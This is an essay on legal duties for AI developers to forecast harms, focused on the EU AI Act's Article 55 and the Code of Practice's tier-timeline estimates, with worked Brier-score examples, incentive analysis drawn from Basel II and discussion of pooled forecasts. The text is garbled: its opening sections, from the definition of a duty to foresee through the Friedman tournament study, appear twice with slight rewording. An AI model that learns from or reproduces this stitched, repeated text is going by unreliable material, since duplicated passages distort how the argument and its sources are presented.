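# What happens to forecast quality when anticipating AI harms becomes a legal duty

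## How a required forecast can be good or bad

A duty to foresee is a legal obligation to identify and assess possible harms before they occur. Since the 1970s, US agencies have written environmental impact statements, which predict how projects such as dams and highways will affect their surroundings. Lawmakers have also asked banks, listed companies and large online platforms for comparable forecasts. Such duties are newer for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models, and one EU text also calls for estimates of when their models will become more dangerous. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

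A company can meet such a duty by finding out something about the future and writing it down in a form that other people can use, or by filing boilerplate (standard wording that would fit almost any company, product or year). The two may look much alike on the day of filing. The difference shows later, if someone carries out an outcome check, which compares what the assessment predicted with what happened.

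### What the duty asks for

A law might require a chemical plant to report every leak, keep its emissions under a fixed limit, or work out what could go wrong next year and plan for it. An inspector can compare a leak report with the facts and measure emissions against the limit. Next year's accidents can't be observed or measured yet, so the inspector has only the plant's own account of what it expects.

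The AI Act contains more than one of these obligations. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, separate its documentation and risk-management duties from its Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The risk-management duties are what scholars of regulation call management-based rules. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) defines these as rules that make firms evaluate the risks their business generates and plan how to manage them. Performance-based rules specify a result and leave the method to the firm. Under management-based rules, the regulator penalises a firm for having no plan or ignoring the plan it has, but not for being wrong about the risks.

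*Regulatory Markets* (2023) observes that the AI Act and the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute, both ask developers to follow a process for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, but neither sets technical performance requirements. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to companies, yet its official documents still contain no specific method for calculating risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues more broadly that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

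Even so, legislators keep adopting such duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found at least one risk-assessment provision in sixteen of the twenty, though most of those sixteen impose the duty on themselves. The EU and South Korea are among those that impose it on companies.

### Four tests of a forecast

Forecast quality here means how specific, checkable, calibrated and discriminating a statement about the future is.

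A specific statement is about the company's own model and a particular harm. "Advanced AI could be misused" is true of every developer and will still be true next year, so a reader learns nothing from it about the company's model.

A checkable forecast has an event, a date and preferably a probability, so that anyone can later tell whether it came true. Even professionals sometimes fail to write one. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reviewed about six years of reports from a strategic intelligence unit whose analysts normally attached numbers to their judgements. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Roughly 16% of the forecasts had no number, only words such as "could" or "might", which the researchers judged too imprecise to convert into one. Among the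 forecasts with numbers, about 20% had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough.

Vague wording can also mislead the person it is meant to inform. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of toppling Fidel Castro at about 30%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that President Kennedy received the estimate in writing as "a fair chance of success" and took this to mean favourable odds.

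Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into coarse bins that matched common verbal expressions. Accuracy fell consistently, so the finer numbers had carried information. This counts against analysts who defend vagueness on the grounds that world politics is too complex for numbers and that a figure like 60% lends false rigour to a gut feeling, though I would be cautious about generalizing from this result.

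## How a required forecast can be good or bad

A duty to foresee is a legal obligation to identify and assess possible harms before they occur. Such duties long predate artificial intelligence. Since the 1970s, US agencies have written environmental impact statements, which predict how a dam or highway will affect its surroundings, and lawmakers have asked for comparable forecasts from banks, listed companies and large online platforms. These duties are newer for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models, and one EU text also calls for estimates of when their models will become more dangerous. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

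A company can meet such a duty by finding out something about the future and writing it down in a form that other people can use, or by filing boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any company, product or year. The two may look much alike on the day of filing, but the difference shows later if someone carries out an outcome check, which compares what the assessment predicted with what happened.

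### What the duty asks for

A law might require a chemical plant to report every leak, keep its emissions under a fixed limit, or work out what could go wrong next year and plan for it. An inspector can compare a leak report with the facts, because the leak has already happened, and can check emissions against the limit with an instrument. For next year's accidents, the inspector has only the plant's own account of what it expects.

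The AI Act contains more than one of these obligations. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, distinguish its documentation and risk-management duties from the Article 73 duty on providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The risk-management duties are what scholars of regulation call management-based rules. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) defines these as rules that require firms to evaluate the risks their business generates and plan how to manage them. Performance-based rules instead specify a result and leave the method to the firm. Under management-based rules, the regulator penalises a firm for having no plan or ignoring its plan, but not for being wrong about the risks.

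Current AI rules closely fit this description. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that the AI Act and the voluntary framework of NIST, the US standards institute, both set out a process for developers to identify, assess and mitigate risks, but neither sets technical performance requirements. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to companies, but neither its original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes the broader criticism that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

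Legislators still keep adopting such duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found at least one risk-assessment provision in sixteen of the twenty, though most of these place the duty on their own governments. The EU and South Korea place it on companies.

### Four tests of a forecast

Forecast quality here means how specific, checkable, calibrated and discriminating a statement about the future is.

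A specific statement is about the company's own model and a particular harm. "Advanced AI could be misused" is true of every developer and will still be true next year, so readers learn nothing from it about that company's model.

A checkable forecast specifies an event, a date and preferably a probability, so that anyone can later tell whether it came true. Even professionals find this hard. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined about six years of reports from an intelligence unit whose analysts normally attached numbers to their judgements. For example, one entry gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. But roughly 16% of the forecasts used only words such as "could" or "might", which the researchers judged too imprecise to convert into a number. Among the forecasts with numbers,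 about 20% had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough.

Vague wording can also mislead the person who asked for the forecast. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of toppling Fidel Castro at about 30%. This reached President Kennedy in writing as "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

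Friedman and colleagues found that precise probabilities carry information that vaguer forecasts lose. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into coarse bins that matched common verbal expressions, and accuracy consistently fell. This counts against the view of some analysts, who defend vagueness on principle because they think world politics is too complex for numbers and a figure like 60% lends false rigour to a gut feeling. But the tournament's questions concerned things like elections, growth rates and nuclear tests, which have a history to reason from. Forecasters have much less history to use when the question is about a first-of-its-kind harm from a new AI model.

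Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

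### Keeping score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

$f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose that three of ten possible harms occur. Anna gave all ten a 30% chance. The squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is 0.49 for each of the three harms that occurred and 0.09 for each of the seven that did not, which averages to 0.21. Ben gave the three a 90% chance and the other seven a 10% chance, so each of his gaps is 0.1 and his average squared gap is 0.01. Carla wrote that each harm "may occur", which gives no probability to score.

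Mandel and Barnes also give a standard breakdown of the score as the variance of the outcomes, minus a discrimination term, plus a calibration error. In the example the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Anna's calibration error and discrimination are both zero, so her score is 0.21. Ben is slightly worse calibrated, since the events that Ben put at 90% all happened, but his discrimination term is the full 0.21, which cancels the variance. A regulator who looked only at calibration would prefer Anna, even though Ben's overall score is better.

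On real data, the intelligence analysts did well. Their mean score over 1,514 forecasts was 0.074, and 94% fell on the correct side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers. When Mandel and Barnes counted "could" and "might" forecasts as 50%, the score worsened to 0.097.

Scoring an AI developer would be harder. Calibration takes many forecasts to establish, and a company that issues five probabilities a year would need decades to show that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score also barely distinguishes a small risk from no risk. If one catastrophe happens in a thousand cases, a forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0.001, and one who says 0.1% every time scores 0.000999. The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes that deliberately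 over-forecasting a rare event can make sense when a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, but that squared-error scores penalize such forecasts heavily.

Intelligence analysts do not make policy, so their predictions can succeed or fail without their involvement, but a developer that foresees a misuse of its model will usually try to prevent it. If the misuse never happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have led the developer to prevent the misuse. The developer can partly address this problem by forecasting what would happen with and without its safeguards, but an outsider can observe only one of the two outcomes.

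### When a higher number costs money

So far the forecasters have had no reason to shade their answers. The meteorologist Allan Murphy treated this as a separate matter. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished quality, the match between forecast and outcome, from consistency, the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really believes. (A third kind of goodness, value, is the benefit to whoever uses the forecast. CAWCR's example of high quality with little value is a prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.)

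The Brier score rewards consistency because it is a "proper" scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. But this ensures honest reporting only if the score is all the forecaster cares about.

The following is an illustration with invented numbers. A company believes that a harm has probability $p$ and reports $r$. Its expected Brier penalty is $p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$, which simplifies to $(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The report affects only the first term, and that term vanishes at $r = p$. Now suppose that each unit of reported probability also costs the company $c$, in extra safeguards or regulatory scrutiny. The total becomes

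$$(r-p)^2 + p(1-p) + cr$$

and it is smallest at $r = p - c/2$. With $p = 0.4$ and $c = 0.4$, the company does best by reporting 0.2, half of what it believes. An honest report would cost it 0.40 in total, the shaded one 0.36. Any risk that the company privately puts at 20% or less goes into the document as zero, so the report no longer separates a 15% risk from a negligible one.

Without scoring, only $cr$ is left, so the company reports zero whatever it believes. Leaving aside any penalty for lying, a firm is in roughly this position when it files an assessment that nobody will ever compare with what actually happens.

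Audits reduce misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an auditor who is more likely to catch a misreport the further it is from the truth. If the illustration includes an expected audit penalty of $a(r-p)^2$, the best report rises to $p - c/(2(1+a))$, which is 0.3 when $a = 1$. Stronger audits bring the report closer to the true value of 0.4, but never all the way to it.

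A legal duty can also push companies to overstate risk. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that putting extra weight on one outcome makes a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose that courts punish a missed harm three times as severely as a false alarm. A company that believes a harm is 40% likely then does best by reporting about 67%. Lawyers do something similar when they list every conceivable harm in a risk section, so that no one can say the company failed to mention one.

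An honest report may rest on very little work. All proper scoring rules reward honesty, but they differ in how much they reward the effort of gathering information, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. A company that has run no tests and truthfully reports its ignorance has done nothing wrong under a proper scoring rule.

Banking provides a real example of forecasts being biased downward. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to determine how much capital they had to hold, with higher estimates requiring more capital. Supervisors approved the switch one loan portfolio at a time, so for some years the same firm could have a loan at one bank whose estimate affected capital and a loan at another whose estimate did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann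 and Vig, 2021) found that, for the same firm in the same year, the reported probabilities were 22 to 29% lower where they determined capital. Estimates that did not affect capital did not show the same downward bias, and the underreporting was greatest where banks had the most to gain from it.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew their estimates of default risk were too low. Yet Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new regime. The bias came in largely with new loans. This suggests that incentives influenced the models themselves, which is much harder for a supervisor to catch than staff lowering individual estimates. The bias persisted in every year to 2012, even though defaults are frequent, well-defined events with good records. Forecasts of rare AI harms have far weaker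 protection against such bias.

### The case for the duty, and the case against

The argument for requiring forecasts is that a developer understands its own model better than any regulator does, and that the technology changes faster than a rulebook can. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI on similar grounds. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), the Society for Risk Analysis' press release on their article, says the central reason is that AI is too varied for prescriptive rules.

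A duty also changes budgets, because a safety team is harder to cut when the law requires its work, and even a reluctant company has to look for harms. Basel II is evidence for this as well as for the distortion. Banks could use their own estimates only after building an extensive risk-management system that satisfied the supervisor, and many ended up with more than a hundred risk models. Filed assessments can also be checked later. Mandel and Barnes could grade their analysts' forecasts years afterwards only because the analysts had written them down, and they note that most intelligence organisations seldom track forecast accuracy this way.

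However, a precise forecast can publicly turn out wrong and be quoted by a plaintiff, so a vague one is safer for the company. The safest option is often to reuse text that a regulator has already accepted, either from last year's forecast or from a competitor's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that compliance with process-based rules of this kind tends to become a tick-box activity, in which the only question is whether the company did what was required.

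Sociologists have studied this drift for decades as symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt procedures that look like obedience to a law but do little to change the behaviour the law addresses. The main work is Lauren Edelman's *Working Law*, on US employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of the book, summarises the central mechanism. Congress banned discrimination in very general terms. Employers responded with grievance procedures and diversity training, which their lawyers presented in court as proof of good faith. Judges first mentioned the procedures in passing, then treated them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as a defence in certain harassment cases. The regulated firms had in effect helped to define compliance. Dobbin concedes that such measures sometimes do good, but says they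 survive because they "work in court".

Edelman's account implies that some laws are more vulnerable than others. *Let's Talk* (2019), which applies it to financial regulation, lists ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries as contributing factors. AI risk assessment seems to involve all three. The law doesn't define "acceptable risk", hardly anyone compares predictions with outcomes, and *Regulatory Markets* points out that most experts on the technical committees of ISO, the international standards body, work for companies that will adopt the standards.

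The accounting scholar Michael Power raises a related worry about audits. As LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance* summarises his account, organisations that must make themselves auditable direct their effort towards whatever an auditor can easily inspect, and lose sight of complex risks and risks that arise between organisations. This would be a problem for a duty meant to find unfamiliar dangers. Power does not think the outcome is inevitable, however, and *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) holds that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add to it.

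Burnat and Davidson turn the same suspicion into a formal model of AI vendors, though the model concerns harm reduction rather than forecasting. A vendor chooses how open to be to inspection and, separately, how much to spend on reducing harm. Openness beyond the required minimum costs money and makes penalties more likely, so the vendor offers only the minimum. If outsiders have little independent means of detecting problems, the vendor also spends too little on reducing harm. In a worked example with illustrative numbers, the probability of harm is 0.37 when customers cannot easily switch vendors and there is no independent audit. Easier switching alone lowers it to 0.27, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. The audit has this effect only if the auditors have real access and a regulator acts on what they find. Burnat and Davidson expect a captured or ceremonial audit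 to contribute very little.

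## The EU duty to estimate when models become more dangerous

Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the EU's duty to foresee on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure.

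Article 55 contains no probabilities or dates, so a few pages of general concern might pass as an assessment if companies had nothing else to go on. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter, produced by working groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led, turns Article 55 into a series of commitments, each with numbered measures. Measure 1.1(2)(c) calls for a tier-timeline estimate, meaning a developer's estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

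### A binding duty and a voluntary Code

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but companies choose whether to sign the Code. *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the Code as a co-regulatory instrument. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

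A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with all of Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way. It does not have to estimate when its models will reach a higher risk tier, because only the Code requires that. Even for signatories, the requirement has only indirect legal force. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code as such, and according to the Code's opening pages, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that leaves out the estimate mainly weakens its evidence that it has met Article 55.

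The part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models already applies, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duties described here.

### The steps that lead up to the estimate

A signatory starts by identifying the systemic risks that its model might pose. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company then looks for others, using incident records and information about similar models. One of the Code's recitals says that companies should also extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends, so they can include a risk that no existing model poses yet.

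For each risk, the company then develops scenarios under Measure 2.2. The measure is one sentence long and requires the number of scenarios and their level of detail to be "appropriate". A careful company might describe a criminal group without specialist skills that uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and then demands a ransom. A less careful one might write that a malicious actor uses the model to cause serious harm, and argue that this is appropriate even though any company could write the same about its own model.

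Measure 3.1 covers information that does not depend on the particular model. It lists eight methods for gathering this information, from web searches to expert panels. One is forecasting general trends, such as growth in computing power or algorithmic efficiency. But the methods are only examples, so a company could choose literature reviews and interviews and make no trend forecast.

Under Measure 3.3 the company builds its scenarios into a risk model. The Code requires the method to be "state-of-the-art" but does not prescribe one. In an invented example, twenty criminal groups a year attempt the hospital attack, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. If testing suggests that the AI model would raise each group's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one success rises to $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. Other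 people can dispute the twenty groups or the 3%, and check both against later evidence.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but Samwald and colleagues left the format open. The company may report a probability distribution or a percentage range next to a range of damage in euros. It may also report "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high impact". The company could therefore report the 46% in the example to the regulator as a single adjective, with the same loss of information as in President Kennedy's "fair chance".

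There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose whether to give a number. For some risks, such as loss of control, there may be no defensible way to turn test results into a percentage, and a forced number might only hide the guesswork. But I think the drafters allowed more discretion than this argument justifies. They could have required a number wherever the company's own risk model produces one.

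The Code also requires a company to review its safety framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate (Measure 1.3). The review covers how the company expects to develop, sell and use its models over the next 12 months, compared with six months for the outlook in model reports. For example, a company that expects its models to start running for days without supervision would have to check whether its current tests cover that.

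### When will a model cross the next tier?

The tier-timeline estimate goes into the safety framework. It depends on the company's risk tiers, which Measure 4.1 requires for each of the four compulsory risks. For example, a company might have three tiers for cyber offence. A first-tier model helps a novice run known attack tools. A second-tier model finds and exploits unknown flaws in ordinary business software by itself, and a third-tier model does the same in well-defended infrastructure. If the company's most capable model is at the first tier, the company must estimate when it will have a second-tier model.

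The framework must also outline the safeguards the company would need at each tier, which makes the estimates useful for planning. If the safeguards for the second tier take nine months to build and the company expects a model to reach that tier in six, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can see that the safeguards would be three months late.

The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company has to justify it and set out the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. Under Measure 3.5, it also has to make its best efforts to gather relevant information from the monitoring of models already on the market, so an unsupported guess would not be enough. The estimate concerns when the company will "have" such a model, which can be months before the public gets it.

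On specificity the measure does well. The estimate concerns the company's own models and one named risk at a time.

The estimate is also easier to check than a forecast of misuse, which the company's own safeguards may keep from coming true. A company can stop criminals from using a model that finds unknown software flaws, but the model can still find them. (This advantage shrinks if the company builds safeguards or risk estimates into its tiers, which the Code permits.)

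The duty is weak where Measure 1.1(2)(c) lets a company give a range of dates without requiring a probability, because the range can't be properly checked without one. Suppose a company estimates that its model will cross the tier between mid-2027 and the end of 2029. If the model crosses it in March 2030, the company can say it meant only that the range was likely. The company could also make the range so wide that no plausible date falls outside it.

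A probability distribution is much better because each date in it gives a separate forecast to grade with the Brier score. In the invented example below, two companies estimate when they will cross a tier, and both cross it in month 15.

| Deadline | Crossed by then? | Company A's probability | Squared gap | Company B's probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | No | 10% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.000 |
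| 12 months | No | 30% | 0.090 | 5% | 0.003 |
| 18 months | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 10% | 0.810 |
| 24 months | Yes | 80% | 0.040 | 20% | 0.640 |
| Average | | | 0.075 | | 0.363 |

Company B scores slightly better for the first year, when nothing happens, but far worse by the end. A regulator who checked only after 12 months would have wrongly concluded that Company B was the better forecaster. Someone who forecast 50% for every deadline would have scored 0.25, which is better than Company B's final score.

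Calibration is harder to establish, because the four deadlines in the table all depend on one event. A company with four risks and one estimate for each might see only a few crossings in several years. But if ten companies each filed estimates for four risks, the AI Office would hold forty forecasts from a single round. These wouldn't be independent, since one advance in training methods could speed up all the companies at once, but they could still show whether developers as a group tend to expect dangerous capabilities too late.

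Discrimination is easier to test. A company might estimate a 70% chance of crossing its next cyber tier within a year and a 10% chance of crossing its next biological one. If it keeps crossing the tiers it rated more likely before those it rated less likely, it has some ability to predict how its models will develop. If it gives every risk the same two-to-four-year range, the estimates don't help it decide which safeguards to build first.

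### What happens to a wrong estimate

The AI Office sees the estimates because signatories must give the Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and again after each update. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what they send.

The AI Office could use some of the Code's requirements to check the estimates against outcomes, although the Code does not require anyone to score them. Companies must keep the information in the framework up to date, and an estimate whose date has passed is plainly out of date. Every update needs a version number and a changelog that explains what the company changed and why, so the AI Office could compare three years of frameworks and see how the expected date moved. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the limits of the company's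 assessments, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. On this reading, a company whose models had always reached tiers earlier than it estimated should leave a larger margin, but it can only do so if it has compared its past estimates with what happened.

A company is not penalised for an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, and a recital describes information about future developments as "subject to change". The lack of a penalty seems right to me, because a company that faced a fine for every missed date would submit the widest range its lawyers could defend. But the Commission can fine a company for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its information requests, as Cornelißen notes, so a company would risk a fine if it told the AI Office one date while its own staff worked to another.

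An early date can still burden a company. Under Measure 4.2, a company that can reasonably foresee that its risks will soon stop being acceptable must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, before it goes ahead. Its security planning must also take account of the capabilities it expects its models to have. An estimate of "within six months" may therefore commit the company to urgent work that "not before 2029" would not. The pressure to give a later date is the same one that led German banks to understate default risks.

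Companies also face some pressure not to place dangerous capabilities too far in the future, because they like to tell investors and recruits that their next models will be far more powerful. If a company promises shareholders an AI scientist next year but tells the AI Office that dangerous biological capability is five years away, the AI Office can read both statements and may ask the company to explain the difference.

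### Choosing an easy tier

A company can make its forecast easy through its choice of tiers, because companies define their own. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached, but the Code does not specify how far beyond.

A company could remove the middle tier from the earlier example, so that its tiers go straight from helping novices to attacking well-defended infrastructure without help. Its estimate for reaching the next tier would become "several years". That may well be accurate and would earn an excellent Brier score, but the company would never have to forecast the most important change in the near future. A company could also add a trivial tier just above its current model, predict reaching it next quarter, and be right every time.

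Neither trick requires a false statement, so a regulator who only compares dates with outcomes would miss both. The AI Office would first have to check whether the gaps between tiers correspond to real changes in danger. Companies must justify their tiers in the framework, so the Office can question those justifications. It could also compare companies. If four developers place a tier at the point where a model finds unknown flaws by itself and a fifth has none there, the fifth should explain why.

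A company might also redefine a tier after filing the estimate. The changelog should show this, but the original forecast then has no outcome, like the ambiguous intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes could not grade. The sensible remedy is to keep grading the old estimate against the old tier, but the Code does not require this.

If tiers do not suit a risk outside the compulsory four, the company may use other criteria to decide whether that risk is acceptable. It then does not have to estimate a timeline for the risk, because Measure 1.1(2)(c) applies only where tiers exist.

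Even when the tiers are well chosen, the company normally decides whether its own model has reached one. Tests of dangerous capability often give no clear answer. A company may apply the stricter safeguards because it can't rule out that its model has reached the tier, which leaves unclear whether the forecast event has happened. Most such disputes would be avoided if the estimate specified in advance which test result would count as reaching the tier.

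### Pooling the companies' forecasts

Measure 1.1(2)(c) lets companies use aggregate forecasts and surveys that they produce with other providers. The natural place to organise these is the Signatory Taskforce, which helps signatories apply the Code consistently. The AI Office set it up in February 2026 and chairs it. At the Taskforce's meeting on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, presented the idea of asking signatories questions twice a year and combining their answers anonymously. Signatories responded with questions about compliance.

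It seems clear from the text of the Code that taking part in a survey would not be enough to meet the duty. A company may take a pooled forecast into account, but its estimate must still concern its own models, and it must justify that estimate.

Suppose five companies estimate the probability that at least one developer will have a model above a certain cyber tier by the end of next year. Their answers are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 20%, and the mean is 27%.

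The choice between the mean and the median matters because companies have an interest in the result. If the company at 60% decides to say 20% instead, the mean falls from 27% to 19% and the median stays at 20%, so the median is harder to manipulate. But the median also leaves out information that only one company has. If the company at 60% is the leader and has just seen alarming test results, it might raise its answer to 95%. The mean would rise to 34%, and the median would not change. The best-informed company may well be the outlier on a question about dangerous capabilities, so it would be unwise to publish only the median, and the AI Office should want to see the whole spread of answers.

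Pooling has a mathematical advantage whichever way the question turns out. If the event happens, the five companies' Brier scores average 0.575, and the pooled mean of 27% scores 0.533. If it doesn't happen, the companies average 0.115 and the mean scores 0.073. The gap is about 0.042 in both cases, which is the variance of the five answers:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o)^2 = (\bar f-o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

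Here $f_i$ is company $i$'s probability, $\bar f$ is the mean and $o$ is the outcome. The last term can't be negative, so the mean forecast never does worse than the companies do on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree. A single company can still beat the mean, as the one at 60% does if the event happens.

The wording of the question matters as much as the arithmetic. Suppose that each company had instead given the probability that *its own* model would cross the tier. The five numbers would then describe five different events, and 27% would not be the probability of anything in particular. It would mean that about 1.35 of the five companies should expect to cross, which is five times 0.27. A regulator would probably care most about the first crossing. If the five events were independent, the chance of at least one would be

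$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.40 \approx 84\%$$

The events are surely not independent, since the companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. But the chance of at least one crossing cannot be lower than 60%, the highest individual answer. Anyone who took a headline figure of 20 or 27% for the chance that some company will soon have such a model would therefore badly underestimate it.

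Anonymity should make the answers more candid. If a company's estimate of 60% is anonymous, nobody can quote it against the company in a lawsuit, and the AI Office cannot use it to ask the company why its safeguards aren't ready. This removes most of the reason to report a lower number than the company believes. Anonymity may also make the exercise easier to defend under competition law, which can restrict rivals from exchanging their plans.

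But anonymity makes companies less accountable for their forecasts. In the example, the company at 5% scores 0.90 if the event happens, which is close to the worst possible score, but the public record would show only the pooled 0.53. The AI Office could not compare a company's anonymous answer with the estimate in its framework, so a company could give 40% in the survey and 5% to the regulator without anyone knowing. Companies would also have little reason to put effort into forecasting, because none could gain a reputation for doing it well.

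Anonymity is also weak with so few participants. A company that answered 60% and learns that the mean of five was 27% can work out that the other four averaged 18.75%. It then knows that its rivals, on average, feel further from the tier than it does. That information isn't harmless, though it's hard to say whether it would slow a race or speed it up.

The survey organiser could keep the names confidential but still score each company and send the result only to that company. It could also publish the group's accuracy without naming anyone, or release the names some years later. Each of these would restore some of the lost accountability. I would worry more about companies copying the pooled figure into their frameworks, which would replace a company-specific forecast with a generic number.

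CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions no decision on pooled forecasts at the meeting, held on 17 July 2026. The participants discussed how data on the use of released models can inform risk assessments. They also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers going ahead because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office insisted that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances. A pooled forecast could lead a company to expect its rivals to cross a tier within months, and the company might then start preparing to use its clause.

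### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have much less information than the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish a summary of the framework only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies may also remove commercially sensitive material, and the expected date of the next big jump in capability is highly sensitive.

OpenAI's public summary of May 2026 contains no tier-timeline estimate, but OpenAI may have included one in the version for the AI Office. Any other signatory whose public framework lacks an estimate may have done the same. Companies also publish separate documents to comply with US state laws, and those do not have to follow the Code's list of contents.

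The secrecy has some justification. A competitor could use the dates to plan its own releases, and an attacker could learn when a model would be worth stealing. But both reasons weaken with time, and by 2029 a 2026 estimate about 2027 will be mostly of historical interest. The AI Office could ask companies to release their estimates once the dates have passed, or could publish a yearly score for the whole industry. Until one of these happens, independent researchers cannot check estimates against outcomes for the one EU text that calls for dates from developers.

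### The AI Office since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Just before enforcement began, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that size is small for testing frontier models but more than enough to compare a few dozen dated estimates with what happened.

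The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. More than thirty companies received requests, and according to Cornelißen, most of them were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

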